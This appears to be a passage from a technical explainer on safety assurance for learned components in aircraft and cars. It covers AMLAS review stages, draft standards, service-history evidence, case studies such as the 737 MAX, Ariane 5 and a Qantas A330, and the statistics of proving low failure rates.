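The process is meant to support a mathematical guarantee. Let E_in be the network's average error on the images used in development, and E_out its expected error over all the images it could meet in operation. Learning theory aims for statements of the form

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

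which means that, with a probability above 1 − δ, the error in operation exceeds the measured one by less than ε. How small ε can be depends on the amount of data and the kind of network.

The simplest case is a finished network that engineers try on n new images, counting each answer as right or wrong. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 images and 99% confidence, ε is about 0.015. If the network gets 1% of the test images wrong, the reviewer can be 99% confident that it will get no more than about 2.5% wrong in operation. This bound is useful, but it is far higher than one failure in a million.

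The guarantee also requires the test images to be independent random samples of what the aircraft will encounter. This is hard to meet because consecutive video frames show almost the same scene, so 10,000 frames from a few landings count as far fewer than 10,000 independent images. The guarantee also covers only the average error. A network that is wrong on 1% of images may make scattered mistakes at every airport, or it may be wrong on every image at one airport in a hundred. The software that smooths the position over time can remove scattered mistakes, but not a mistake that lasts for the whole approach.

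### Six stages of review

The most detailed published method for reviewing a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages. Each stage produces part of an assurance case, which links claims to evidence, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a result is bad. The paper uses the example of a car that must recognise stop signs, and the method can be applied in the same way to the runway network.

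**Scoping.** The review starts with the safety requirements for the whole aircraft and a description of the system and its surroundings. Engineers use these to derive what the network must do, without yet mentioning machine learning. For the stop-sign detector, they considered the car's speed and braking distance and required it to find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The runway network would need limits on position error at each distance, for hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility. The reviewer checks that each limit follows from a hazard and that the description of the conditions is complete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) also treats these definitions as central to learning assurance. A description like "good weather" should fail because it doesn't make clear whether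 a low sun over a wet runway is included.

**Requirements for the network.** The engineers now translate those needs into quantities they can measure on a trained model, which is easy to get wrong. The stop-sign detector had three safety requirements, covering missed signs, false detections and errors in position. Paterson and colleagues replace them with a single combined score, which must be at least 0.90. The score can be high even if one of its parts is bad, so they say the developers must also show that reaching that threshold guarantees each original requirement. For a runway, a one-pixel error corresponds to a much larger position error from far away than from close up, so a limit in pixels could be too loose at long range. The reviewer can ask experts to judge the translation or have it tested in simulation, where it fails if a simulated network meets every measured requirement and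 the aircraft still lands short.

**Data.** The developers then specify and collect three sets of images: one for development, one for their own tests and one that they never see, for the final verification. The AMLAS criteria for the data are relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The reviewer would check whether the images came from a similar camera, whether the labels are right when trees hide a corner of the runway, and whether there are enough examples of rare but dangerous conditions. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. The stop-sign example has only six features, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four values each, but these give 1,728 combinations. The developers in that example find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones, so the reviewer also has to decide whether the artificial rain is realistic enough. The data should fail the review if images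 from the same landing appear in both the development and verification sets, because the network would then be tested partly on landings used to develop it.

**Training.** Developers usually train many candidate networks and keep one. They log each decision, including the network type, the training settings and the reasons for the final choice. The reviewer checks that the log justifies these choices and that the chosen network meets its requirements on the developers' own test images. The more networks the developers try, the more likely one is to do well by luck. If they pick the best of 1,000 candidates using the same 10,000 images, the margin in the earlier calculation grows from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. A log that leaves out the discarded candidates is therefore a reason to reject the evidence.

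**Verification.** A separate team now tests the network on the images held back for testing. Paterson and colleagues want the testers to look for faults, so this set should contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than ordinary operation does. For runway images, these might include a straight road beside the airfield, or haze combined with a low sun. The error rate on such a set is not the rate in service, which would have to be estimated from a separate random sample. Mathematical proof can sometimes help. For a given image, a tool may be able to prove that simulated fog below a certain level does not change the network's answer. But such proofs apply only to small changes to the images tested, and they do not yet work for many networks of industrial size. The review fails if the testers were not independent, or if the network misses a requirement or stops working in fog that pilots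 can expect to meet.

**Deployment.** Finally, the developers install the network on the aircraft's computer. This may require storing the parameters with fewer digits, which can make the network less accurate, so they run the verification tests again. They also list what the network depends on, such as the type of camera, and arrange to monitor these things in service. Reviewers should withhold approval if the installed network uses a different software library that nobody has tested, or if a monitor can raise an alarm but nobody has decided what the aircraft should do next. Even careful reviewers can miss a hazard. After a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer went into use, its AMLAS reviewers had to return to the hazard analysis because the system could classify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue.

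Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to define precise safety metrics for a network or justify the data requirements on safety grounds. A reviewer can therefore confirm that the developers balanced their data, but cannot say how much a given imbalance raises the risk of a crash. The applications of AMLAS so far, which include a wildfire alarm and an emergency brake for cars, show that engineers can carry out the method, but not how often the resulting systems fail.

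Daedalean followed the W-shaped process for its landing aid and flew about twenty approaches in Florida with FAA researchers present. The company's own assessment was that the system performed well and that the company understood the failures. Twenty approaches are far too few to measure how often a rare failure occurs.

### A standard that stops at level C

SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, want to turn learning assurance into a formal standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The draft treats one or more networks, together with the data processing they need, as a single "machine learning constituent". Existing rules still apply to everything around it.

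The review starts from the aircraft's hazard analysis and the requirements for the constituent. Reviewers then check a list of objectives for data, training and performance, which becomes more demanding as the possible harm increases. A constituent is ineligible for approval from the start if its network keeps learning in service or if the hazard analysis puts it above level C.

The runway network might therefore qualify if it only advises a pilot who can see the runway. If it landed an airliner by itself and a wrong answer could cause a crash, it would need level A, and the draft would not apply. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit also excludes learned components that have no backup and whose failure would be catastrophic.

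EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard, ED-324, as a draft, with publication now planned for 31 December 2026. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but it missed that date.

EASA's rules are also still proposals. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Public comments closed in March 2026. AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general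 rules to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026 the agency also released a draft of the third issue of its AI concept paper, which is guidance, not law. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and AI that operates with little or no human involvement. Comments closed on 12 August. Manufacturers need not wait for all this to be settled, since EASA already applies its earlier concept papers to individual projects through special conditions.

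### Does a good process lead to few failures?

DO-178C does not guarantee any particular failure rate, and it states that engineers cannot use a software level in a safety calculation as they would use the failure rate of a pump. Yet regulators accept level A software in functions that are allowed to fail only about once in a billion hours, so in practice they treat the standard's development process as if it made failures extremely rare.

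There is reasonable evidence that careful work removes faults. Michael Fagan, who developed formal code inspections at IBM, reported in *Advances in Software Inspections* (1986) that they found 82% of the errors in one company's program and 93% in two others. These percentages exclude errors that nobody ever found, so the true figures were probably lower. Diaz and Sligo, in *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (1997), compared projects that Motorola had graded from 1 to 5 for process maturity. Projects at grade 5 had about a seventh as many defects per line of code as those at grade 2, though better teams may have both better processes and fewer defects.

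*Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (Andy German, 2003) reports on an analysis of aircraft programs that had already been through DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. The analysts found no noticeable difference in anomaly density between level A and level B code, but a large difference between programming languages. This gives no support to the idea that the extra work at level A makes software ten or a hundred times safer. It doesn't show that the levels are useless, because A and B share almost all their objectives and few anomalies would ever endanger an aircraft.

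Counting faults is also a poor way to predict failures. Edward Adams studied large IBM programs in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984) and found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A small minority of faults caused most of the failures. A review could therefore remove nine faults out of ten and barely change the failure rate, if the remaining tenth included the faults that cause most failures.

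*Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report by a committee of the US National Academies, found little systematic evidence on how well different development methods work, partly because hardly anybody collected good data on software failures. The committee concluded that developers should state exactly what properties the system must have and what they assume about its surroundings, and then provide evidence that others can check, because following a process is not enough. Process still matters, since without it nobody can be sure that the tested program is the one in the aircraft. For a network that locates runways, developers would have to state how often it may misplace one and in what conditions, as well as show that they completed every stage of the process.

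### The assumption behind the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX went through a full certification review, but the hazard that destroyed two of the aircraft lay in an assumption about pilots. Boeing had added flight control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS did what its requirements specified, but it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor made it push the nose down repeatedly, and the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 killed 346 people.

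Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It classed the effect in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to notice the movement quickly and correct it with the usual controls. It tested this in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had simulated only the unwanted movement and not the failed sensor that could cause it. A failed sensor also shook the pilot's control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. Nobody had examined whether pilots would react as quickly with all of this happening at once.

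During development, Boeing made the assumption more dangerous by increasing how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that some FAA flight test staff knew of the increase but that key certification engineers did not.

Better tracing from requirements to code would not have prevented the accidents, because the requirements were unsafe. A reviewer who follows only the six stages of AMLAS could miss a similar problem, because AMLAS explicitly assumes that the aircraft's safety engineers have already identified the right requirements for the learned component. For the runway network, the dangerous assumption might be that wrong guidance is a minor nuisance because the pilot can look out of the window, when the low sun that confuses the camera could also dazzle the pilot. A reviewer should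 ask to see pilots tested in low sun, with guidance that drifts slowly towards the wrong strip of tarmac.

### What the safety record can support

Defenders of DO-178C reply that the MAX was a failure of system engineering, and that the standard is meant only to ensure that software meets the requirements it is given. Airliners have made hundreds of millions of flights with certified software, and defenders know of no passenger death caused by such software failing to meet its requirements.

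In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. The flight computers had acted on false spikes in sensor data. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced this to a limitation in the algorithm's design. The designers had not foreseen that pattern of spikes, and the programmers had made no coding mistake. The Bureau knew of only one such event in over 28 million flight hours.

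The safety record of certified aircraft is good evidence that they are safe, but weaker evidence that design review made them safe. Pilots and backup systems also keep software faults from causing accidents, and manufacturers reuse code that has already flown for years. The National Academies committee could not tell which parts of the standard had helped, and thought some of the benefit might come from the careful habits the standard encourages.

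This record would be even harder to extend to learned components. When certified software has contributed to accidents, the problem has mostly been in the requirements. A network has no complete written requirements below the highest level, so its training images serve as the requirements instead. If those images include no runway with a road beside it, the developers have unintentionally left out a requirement, and the network can pass every test drawn from the same images. Learning assurance gives reviewers a systematic way to look for such gaps. But nobody yet has a long record of networks approved in this way, so the review alone cannot establish that the failure rate is low. Engineers who need a figure for that rate have to combine the review with evidence from operation.

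## When past operation counts as evidence

A component's record of flying on thousands of aircraft for years without failing is evidence of its reliability only if somebody can show which version was running, in what conditions, and that a failure would have been noticed. Engineers call such a record a service history. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, allows manufacturers to use one in place of some of the objectives of a design review, but regulators have seldom accepted this for software.

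### What an assessor asks

The provision goes back to DO-178B, the 1992 version of the standard. It defines service history as a continuous period in which software runs in a known environment while somebody records its successive failures. Manufacturers wanted to use this option for software from other industries or from less critical aircraft functions, often without the development records that a full review requires. The standard gave them little guidance, so the FAA paid for a *Software Service History Handbook* (2002), by Ferrell and Ferrell, which turns the provision into worksheets for an assessor. These are some of the questions:

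| Condition | What the assessor asks | What can spoil the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Known, stable version | Which version was running when each problem occurred? Has anyone changed the software without a record? | Some users installed a patch and others did not |
| Complete problem reporting | Did all users know that the vendor was collecting problems? Does a repeated problem count each time? Does the software signal its own errors? | Users found a way round a problem and stopped reporting it |
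| Similar operation | Will people use the same functions and modes, with similar training? Did users previously catch errors that the new system would act on? | The new use needs a function that hardly ever ran |
| Similar computing environment | Are the hardware, timing, memory and input data comparable? | Fault protection in the old computer hid the software's errors |
| Defensible count of use | Are hours the right unit, or landings, or requests? How many copies were running? Did anyone restart the clock after a major change? | Most of the hours come from a different kind of use |

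The last condition can exclude nearly all of a large service record. In one of the handbook's examples, 10,000 copies of a program are in use, but only ten run in conditions like the proposed ones, so only those ten can support a failure rate. Similarly, software that runs only during landing gets little use on a ten-hour flight, so the assessor should count landings rather than flight hours.

After a major change to the software, the earlier hours of operation may no longer count as evidence. DO-178B has no rule for deciding whether they do. Many statistical models start again from zero because the program that produced the record is no longer in use, while others try to correct for the change. Ferrell and Ferrell also have the assessor check whether the manufacturer set an acceptable error rate before it analysed the data, since otherwise it could choose a rate that its product already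 meets.

Even a perfect service record covers only part of what a design review covers. About 60% of DO-178B's objectives concern verification, and years of use resemble several kinds of testing, but they provide no direct evidence of how the developers planned the software or controlled its quality. Error-handling routines also tend to go untested in use, because they seldom run when all is well. Committees tried to draw up tables of which objectives a service history could replace, but never won general agreement. They also could not agree on a minimum number of hours for each level of criticality.

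A companion volume, *Software Service History Report* (2002), points out that a manufacturer can ignore an unfixed safety problem in the record only if the old use doesn't resemble the new one, and in that case it must also give up the record. Experience from a different environment still has some value, because unfamiliar conditions may expose hidden faults that familiar ones would not, but it cannot provide a failure rate for the new use.

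### Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5

The best-known case of a good record that did not carry over to a new system is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The rocket reused inertial guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. One function, which aligned the instruments that sense the rocket's motion, was useful only before lift-off. It kept running after lift-off because of a launch sequence that Ariane 4 had once used and Ariane 5 did not.

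Early in flight, Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4. In the alignment function, a value related to this speed had to fit in a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the error shut down the guidance unit. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had just failed for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, began to break up and self-destructed less than a minute into the flight.

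On Ariane 4 the value had always stayed within the limit, so a thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights would have provided no evidence about what happened above it. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the specification for the guidance unit did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. With that trajectory, the engineers could have compared the two rockets' speeds and noticed the problem. Ferrell and Ferrell conclude that studying either the new operation or the new environment could have revealed it.

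They think their other example would have been harder to foresee. The American Patriot missile system was designed to shoot down aircraft and run for hours at a time. In the 1991 Gulf War, its operators used it against ballistic missiles and left it switched on for days. A small error in its clock grew until the system failed to intercept a Scud missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The software met its specification, but people were now using it for a different job.

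### Why most aircraft records fail

DO-178C kept the service history option, again without specifying how much history is enough, so manufacturers and regulators had to settle that case by case. The FAA therefore commissioned a study from the electronics company Thales. In *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) developed two ways of judging a service record.

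Their "bottom-up" route follows the existing guidance and resembles the handbook's worksheets, but arranges the questions as a series of decisions. The manufacturer first considers how critical the product is and whether users would notice its failures. If the product is critical, the manufacturer must also examine how novel and complex it is and what development records exist. If the answer to any of the detailed questions is no, the manufacturer should reconsider whether the data are suitable.

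The manufacturer then compares the old and new operating environments. It checks for differences in the part number, the connections to other equipment, which functions are switched on and how their thresholds are set, as well as in the amount, frequency and range of the data the product receives. If the old and new uses share only some operating modes, the claim may be limited to those modes. If the manufacturer can't identify such modes and has no other evidence about the differences, it has to drop the claim and test the product instead.

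Even after a service record passes these checks, the manufacturer must still estimate a failure rate from it. To do this, the manufacturer fits a statistical model to the failures and uses it to predict the average time between them. Many such models exist, but the industry has not agreed how well a model must fit the data, or how to translate a good fit into a minimum number of flight hours.

Most paths through these decisions end with the manufacturer discarding the record. Mutuel and colleagues blame much of this on how companies collect the data. An airline wants its aircraft back in the air quickly, which leaves little time to investigate a fault. Its report may omit how many hours the equipment had flown. A repair centre may replace and throw away a whole set of components without finding out which one failed. For software, the reports often don't show whether a problem came from a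 programming error, a hardware fault or a bad system requirement.

They thought the bottom-up route could work at most for level D, where a failure has only minor effects. They reported that, in practice, regulators were considering service experience only for level D electronic hardware and not for software at all. They had no actual software service data, so most of their examples came from hardware.

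The FAA's later guidance gives past operation a narrower role. Its 2017 circular on aircraft software, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, recognises DO-178C, so manufacturers can still use the service history option. Before they reuse software approved under older versions of the standard, they must review its usage history and plan how to resolve any safety problems relevant to the new aircraft. If the software was approved at too low a level, they must upgrade its development evidence even if the history is clean. The circular uses past operation mainly to find problems in software, which takes far less data than proving that the software is good.

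### A million hours for level A

The second route in the 2016 study, called "top-down", would make service history much easier to use. It treats the product largely as a black box and sets a minimum period of operation, in "equivalent flight hours", for each level. The target rates are those for large airliners.

| Level | Target for the aircraft-level failure | Proposed minimum period | Failures allowed in the record |
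|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below one in a billion hours | More than 1,000,000 hours | None |
| B | Below one in 10 million hours | More than 10,000 hours | A preset number of minor ones |
| C | Below one in 100,000 hours | More than 100 hours | A preset number of minor ones |
| D | Below one in 1,000 hours | More than 1 hour | No stated limit |

Level E needs no minimum period. For the other levels, the manufacturer also has to describe the product, in more detail as the level rises. At level D, the manufacturer describes the product's inputs and outputs. Level C adds its internal parts and how they work together, and levels A and B add how its inputs and outputs control each other. For levels A to C, independent people must develop part of the description.

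A million hours looks far too short for a target of one failure in a billion. The explanation is that the target applies to the aircraft, while the record applies to one part. Let P be the highest acceptable rate of the aircraft-level failure, and C the part's contribution to it, which can be read as the share of the part's failures that would cause it. The minimum period T is then

T = C / P

For level A, P is one in a billion. A period of a million hours therefore implies that C is 0.001, meaning that only one in a thousand failures of the part would bring down the aircraft. The periods for levels B, C and D follow from the same value of C.

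The reasoning is sound if C is that small. Suppose a display sometimes goes blank, but the pilots have other instruments and would lose control only once in a thousand such failures. The display can then fail a thousand times more often than the aircraft is allowed to crash. The proposed periods draw on statistics for large airliners, but a single value cannot suit every product. Mutuel and colleagues acknowledge that C may be hard to establish for a particular part, and that a manufacturer who did establish it would still have no guarantee of acceptance.

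For a component without a backup, C may be close to 1, which raises the minimum period to a billion hours. A million hours would be far too few, because a component that caused a catastrophe once in five million hours, 200 times the target rate, would still have an 82% chance of completing them without a failure. The proposal is therefore least useful for components without a backup, even though their need for another source of evidence is greatest.

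The study also assumes that design faults cause failures as often as random faults do. It does so for lack of relevant statistics, and because this lets it use targets that regulators derived for random failures. But unlike a worn bearing, which can fail on any flight, a design fault causes a failure only under particular conditions. The fault in Ariane 4's guidance software would never have appeared on that rocket, however long it flew, but it appeared on Ariane 5's first flight.

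The formula also makes too little allowance for luck. The required period is the time in which a part that is just acceptable would fail once on average. Such a part has a 37% chance of getting through that period without failing, and one twice as bad still has a 14% chance. At level D, the implied limit for the part is one failure per hour, and a product that failed every two hours on average would have a 61% chance of passing a one-hour test.

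The 2008 incident in which a Qantas A330 pitched down allows a rough check with real data. There was one such event in 28 million flight hours. At that rate, about 96% of million-hour records would not contain one, even though the flaw was there the whole time. A million hours without such an event would therefore have been weak evidence that the design had no dangerous flaw. This is not a direct test of the level A target, because the aircraft did not crash.

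Mutuel and colleagues described the top-down route as promising but said it needed more research. No certification project had used it, and using it would have required changes to the rules.

### The billion-hour rule for cars

Industrial and automotive standards call this argument "proven in use". IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, allows it only for a component with a clearly restricted and specified function. The engineers must document that its past conditions of use were the same as the new ones, or close enough, and analyse any differences. Hours of past operation count only if operators effectively detected and reported the component's failures. The permitted rate of dangerous failures depends on the required safety level. At the highest level, the limit for a function that works continuously is one per 100 million hours.

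ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, gives explicit service periods. It grades hazards from A to D, with D the most severe, the reverse of the order in aviation. A manufacturer counts "observable incidents", which are failures reported to it that the component caused and that could have violated a safety goal. At level D, these must occur less than once in a billion hours. A manufacturer that has seen no incidents needs 1.2 billion hours of service to show this. The next section explains how the extra 0.2 billion follows from the 70% confidence that the standard requires. The figure is 120 million hours for levels B and C and 12 million for level A.

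Car makers can reach such totals because they sell so many cars. A million cars driven for an hour a day would accumulate 1.2 billion hours in a little over three years. All the cars would have to contain the same component, or versions whose differences the manufacturer could show to be harmless.

The automotive figure is 1,200 times the one proposed for the most critical aircraft software, although the target in both cases is one dangerous failure in a billion hours. A factor of 1,000 comes from the assumed contribution C, and the remaining factor of 1.2 comes from the confidence level. But ISO 26262 counts only failures that could have been dangerous, whereas the aviation proposal allows no failure of any kind at level A.

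Both standards depend on failures being reported to the manufacturer. A driver whose car brakes for no reason on an empty road may not report it. If only one incident in ten is reported, a record with no reports is compatible with ten times as many incidents as calculated. A larger fleet doesn't solve this, because unreported incidents increase with operating hours.

### Which network produced the record?

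The first of the handbook's conditions is the easiest for a learned component to meet, as long as its developers stop training it. They can compute a digital fingerprint of its parameters and confirm that every aircraft or car has identical parameters. The fingerprint also has to cover the software that prepares the images and runs the network, and the record should state the camera type, because a change in any of these can change the network's output.

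When developers correct ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes trace the change through the code and show that most functions are unaffected, so their service history still counts. Nobody can do this for a retrained network. The cautious course is to count service history from zero after each retraining, but a developer who releases a new network every month may then never accumulate a long record. Later evidence can sometimes justify carrying over part of the old record, and deciding when it does is a problem for the approval of updates.

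The top-down route would be no easier. A manufacturer could describe a network's inputs and outputs well enough for level D, but for level C it would also have to describe what the internal parts do and how they work together. It could list the network's layers and connections, but that would not explain how they distinguish a runway from a road.

### What counts as a similar environment?

The Ariane engineers could have compared two numbers, but a similar check would not be enough for the runway-finding network described earlier. Its inputs are images, and pixel brightness stays within the same fixed limits at every airport. A check on the range, amount and frequency of the data would therefore show no difference between a dry runway in Florida and a snow-covered one in Norway, even though moving the network from one to the other may make it much less accurate.

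Image networks sometimes change their answer after an alteration that a person can't see, so a network may treat two scenes differently even when they look alike to an assessor. No one has a general measure of similarity between images that predicts whether an error will follow. Engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional program will behave as expected on inputs that fall between two they have tested, but they seldom have grounds to assume this about a large network.

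For a network, a similar environment must have both similar conditions and a similar operational profile, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs. Suppose a network fails on half of all approaches with a low sun over a wet runway, and on no others. These conditions occur on one approach in 10,000 at its first airports, so it fails on average once in 20,000 approaches and has a 78% chance of completing 5,000 without a failure. At a new airport where they occur on one approach in 100, it fails on average once in 200, even though every condition there also occurred at the first airports.

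An assessor could divide the service record by condition and check that each important condition has enough use, but this may leave little data for each one. The stop-sign detector in the AMLAS example had 1,728 combinations of weather, light and other features. A million hours spread evenly over them would leave fewer than 600 hours each, and real driving is far from even, so some would have much less. The method also works only for features that somebody recorded. If the network depends on the colour of the runway paint and nobody recorded it, the assessor could not tell from the record that the paint in the new environment is a different colour.

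In practice, developers can deal with this by claiming less. In the bottom-up route, a manufacturer could limit its claim to the operating modes that both uses share. The developers of the runway network could limit theirs to the airports, cameras, seasons and weather in which the network has a substantial record. A record from other conditions would still help them find faults, as it does for ordinary software, and improve the next version.

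### Who notices a wrong answer?

One of the handbook's questions is whether the software alerts its user when it has made an error. Ferrell and Ferrell note that some products carry on with wrong results. A conventional program may do this, but it may also crash or produce an obviously impossible value. A network almost always gives an answer in the right form, so when the runway network mistakes a road for a runway, it still returns a neat runway outline.

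Past operation counts as evidence only if somebody compares the system's output with the truth. A pilot in clear weather can see that the landing guidance is pointing at a road, but in haze the pilot may notice only that the approach felt odd, and report nothing. If a driverless car fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, nobody in the car has any reason to suspect an error, though the same error might kill a pedestrian who stepped into the road.

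Records from supervised use need particular care. The handbook's assessor asks whether users caught errors in the past, and how much of the good record is due to the system around the product. Suppose pilots used the runway network as an adviser for 100,000 approaches and no aircraft landed in the wrong place. That would be evidence about the pilots and the network together, but weak evidence about an aircraft that followed the network automatically, unless the record also included each time a pilot ignored or corrected the network's guidance.

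Mutuel and colleagues recommend building recording functions into a product from the start, because data collected as an afterthought seldom meet the need. The runway network could store its images and its estimates of the aircraft's position, which the operator could later compare with accurate satellite data. The operator could then find errors that no pilot noticed and count near misses as well as accidents.

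Other networks have no such reference. For a system that reads medical scans, the correct answer may emerge only months later, from a biopsy or the patient's decline, and patients whom the system wrongly clears may never have the biopsy. The hospital could ask specialists to re-read a random sample of scans without seeing the system's answers. But if they re-read one scan in 50, only 20,000 of a million scans would count towards a claim about missed cancers, because the rest would not have been properly checked. Even fewer would count if the specialists tend to miss the same cancers as the system.

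## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

Once an assessor accepts a service record as relevant and complete, the strength of the claim depends on how long the system ran. The simplest calculation assumes the assessor knows nothing else about the system, not even how its developers designed it.

### Three divided by the hours

Assume that the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then

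P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

The assessor doesn't know λ, but can rule out rates that would make such a good record very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a failure-free record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives λt = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

λ < 3/t

After 3,000 hours without a failure, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 hours. A stricter limit requires proportionally more failure-free hours.

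| Claimed limit on failures | Hours needed with no failure | Time for one unit | Time for 1,000 units | Hours needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours | 4,700 |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 125 days | 4.7 million |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years | 4.7 billion |

For a different confidence level C, the 3 becomes −ln(1 − C). At the 70% confidence that ISO 26262 requires, this is 1.2, so car makers need 1.2 billion hours without an incident to support a limit of one incident per billion hours. The same rule applies to systems that act on demand, with demands in place of hours. At 95% confidence, supporting a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 demands without a failure.

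The last column of the table allows for one failure during the test. The probability of seeing no more than one failure is e^(−λt)(1 + λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 4.7. A single failure therefore raises the required time by more than half, and a second would raise it to 6.3 divided by the claimed rate.

Before the test begins, the assessor has to decide how many failures to allow. Suppose a manufacturer plans a test that allows no failures, sees one and then extends the test from 3/λ to 4.7/λ hours. A system whose failure rate is exactly the limit, λ, can now pass with either no failures in the first 3/λ hours or one failure in that period and none in the extension. This raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

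### Even odds for the next stretch

An operator may care less about the failure rate than about whether the system will get through the next year. To calculate that probability, an assessor starts with a prior, a belief about λ before seeing the record, and updates it using Bayes' rule. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, represented ignorance by a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the updated belief about λ has the density te^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over this density gives

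P(no failure in the next s hours) = ∫ e^(−λs) te^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. If s equals t, the answer is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another. Its chance of surviving another ten years is 1/11, or about 9%. For a 99% chance of one failure-free year, the record would have to contain 99 failure-free years.

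Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the flat prior is rather unrealistic. It makes a rate between five and six failures an hour as plausible as a rate below one, which nobody would believe of software that had already passed its developers' tests. They therefore also tried more favourable priors. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of running another million without failure. The assessor would have to believe before the test that this chance was already 46%, based on other evidence such as a design review, because the test would add only four percentage points.

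### Two warnings from 1993

Littlewood and Strigini concluded from this arithmetic that nobody could yet validate "ultra-high dependability" in complex software. They did not think the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours was needlessly strict. Even at that rate, one critical system would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

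They also considered whether debugging could shorten the test, since a program should improve each time its developers fix a fault. In test data from a command and control system, the total running time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

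Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They modelled a program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, so its chance of failing within t hours is approximately 1 − e^(−Ktp). For that chance to be at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, the average time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one unit to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 units.

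Butler and Finelli then extrapolated the debugging records of six programs to see when each would meet the target. For one program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last would take 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumed that a trend fitted to the first six faults would continue through the next 17.

They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to about 1.3 years. But a flight control system can't benefit because it handles ten or more inputs a second. Slower systems also tend to need more time for each input, and somebody or something has to check every answer.

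Faster computers have since made large simulated tests more practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted this but pointed out that confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on the "oracle", the method used to decide whether each answer is right. A billion simulated landings are weak evidence if the simulator renders fog poorly. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

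Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with engineers who had cited these results in defence of aviation's reliance on design review. They thought that if a calculation gives limited grounds for confidence before a system enters service, people should know this when they decide whether to accept the risk. The calculation does not show that the system is unsafe, because a program may be far better than its test record can prove.

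### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by the 2013 rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

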